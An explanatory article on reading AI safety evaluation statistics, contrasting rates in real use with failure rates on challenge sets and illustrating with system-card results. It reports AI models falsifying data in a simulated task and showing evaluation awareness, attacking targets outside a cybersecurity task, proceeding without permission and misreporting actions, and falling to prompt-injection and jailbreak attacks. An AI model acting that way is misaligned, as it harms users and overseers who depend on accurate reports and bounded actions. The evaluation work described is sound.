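| "The assistant failed in 0.09% of 100,400 tests." | Averages over both sets, so the result depends on their sizes | "It failed in an estimated 6 of every 100,000 conversations. On two challenge strata, it failed on 12% and 33% of prompts." |
| "The assistant is 99% safe." | Does not say 99% of what | "At 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of June's conversations did not contain the failure." |
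| "The assistant gives harmful answers 20% of the time." | Treats a challenge failure rate as a rate in use | "It failed on 80 of 400 prompts chosen to provoke the failure." |
| "We found no failures." | Gives no upper bound | "We found none in 10,000 random conversations, so the upper bound is 30 per 100,000." |
| "Violations will rise by 40%." | Gives no starting rate | "We expect violations to rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies." |

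Percentages close to 100 are hard to read, even when the report names the population. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 violations per 100,000, is easier to understand. OpenAI changed its simulation between the two cards, so we can't conclude that harassment fell by four fifths.

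The GPT-5.4 card also converts a challenge result into an expected rate. OpenAI tests for harmful stereotypes with more than 600 prompts that often drew biased answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. It describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the measured bias by 10. A constant factor needs evidence for each model and type of failure. No single factor fitted OpenAI's data on disallowed content from GPT-5.4.

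Comparisons between models should include how the test prompts were selected. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so a fair summary is that Astra resists attacks designed for its predecessors much better than they do. Attackers who design new prompts for Astra may succeed more often.

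A result of zero is informative only if the number of attempts is reported with it. Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. According to the OpenAI card, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the rule of three, the upper bound for those 20,000 runs is 15 per 100,000. This bound applies only to that scenario, and Apollo found so many signs of evaluation awareness that it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

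The number of attempts also changes what a percentage above zero means. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 selected attacks in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but to 8.5% per attempt if attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. None of these percentages shows what share of agent tasks will go wrong in real use, because that also depends on how often agents encounter such attacks.

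### Limits and inconclusive results

A developer should set a limit on the failure rate in each table before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer can easily accept whatever rate the model got. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

Suppose the invented assistant's developer allows at most 20 failures per 100,000 conversations. The result is a pass if the upper bound is below 20, a fail if the lower bound is above 20, and inconclusive otherwise. The assistant's estimate is 6 and its upper bound is 87, so the result is inconclusive. To bring the upper bound down to 20, reviewers would have to read about 53,000 unflagged conversations instead of 5,000 and still find no failures. The developer could instead release the assistant to fewer users while collecting more data,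 but should not record the result as a pass.

Companies sometimes hold back a model because of test results. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," although it had improved in other respects.

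### When the two results disagree

Once both results are clear enough to call good or bad, there are four possible combinations:

| Natural rate | Challenge failure rate | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No known problem, or tests that miss it | Write new challenge prompts and keep sampling after release |
| Low | High | A weakness that ordinary users rarely encounter | Decide by severity and by how easily someone could exploit it |
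| High | Low | A cause that the challenge set does not cover, or false alarms | Check the flags, then build a stratum from the confirmed failures |
| High | High | A known weakness that affects ordinary users | Fix it before release, then test with new prompts and a new random sample |

When both rates are low, the developer should check whether the challenge set is saturated and whether the model recognized the tests.

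A model that fails often on a challenge set but rarely in real use may be acceptable if the harm is mild. *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, says it matters little that someone can provoke hateful statements if they are rare in practice. The review treats the model's poor score on gore as a possible symptom of a wider loss of control. A developer could test this by checking whether the model also got worse on other strata.

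The challenge set may also point to a simple remedy. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions would prevent most of these attacks, but the 95% interval for the remaining rate extends to about 1.4%, which is high for such serious behavior.

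If the natural rate is high but the challenge failure rate is low, the developer should check whether the grader's false alarms have inflated the natural rate. If reviewers confirm the failures, the developer can sort them by situation and write new challenge prompts for each common pattern. The sexual-content results for GPT-5.6 Sol resemble this case because the forecast rose while the challenge score slightly improved. Reading the additional violations in the simulation might show which kind of request the challenging prompts leave out.

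When the failure rate is high in both the random sample and the challenge set, the challenge set probably contains the cause of at least some real failures. The developer can use matched pairs to find that cause and to test a fix with little effort before drawing a new random sample.

### Severe harms and common ones

A low natural rate cannot show that a severe harm is under control. The invented assistant's 70 failures a month may be tolerable if they are rude remarks, but not if they are usable help with a biological weapon.

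The natural rate also depends on how many people are trying to cause the failure, which can change suddenly. A person who tries ten of the assistant's 400 challenge prompts has about a 90% chance of causing at least one failure. Suppose someone publishes the prompts and 20 people make 50 attempts each. These 1,000 conversations would add only 0.1% to the month's traffic but produce about 200 failures, raising the natural rate from 7 to 27 per 100,000.

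For harms like these, the decision should rest mainly on the challenge results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, tested an early variant of the model with its separate biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. Ordinary users would not have encountered it, and a random sample of product traffic would probably have missed it. The retest used the same task, so testing with new prompts would give better evidence that the fix works more widely.

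A good challenge score is equally weak evidence that a failure is uncommon in real use. Even if the 400 prompts had been a random sample of real use and the assistant had passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 750 per 100,000 conversations. The prompts may also miss the situations in which the assistant fails, which may be why GPT-5.4 had a perfect challenge score on non-violent wrongdoing but still helped some users with it.

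Common failures can matter even when each one does little harm. At GPT-5.4's observed rate, 100 million replies would include about 322,000 with fabricated facts. A developer needs a random sample of real use to decide whether that rate is acceptable, or whether a new version has lowered it.
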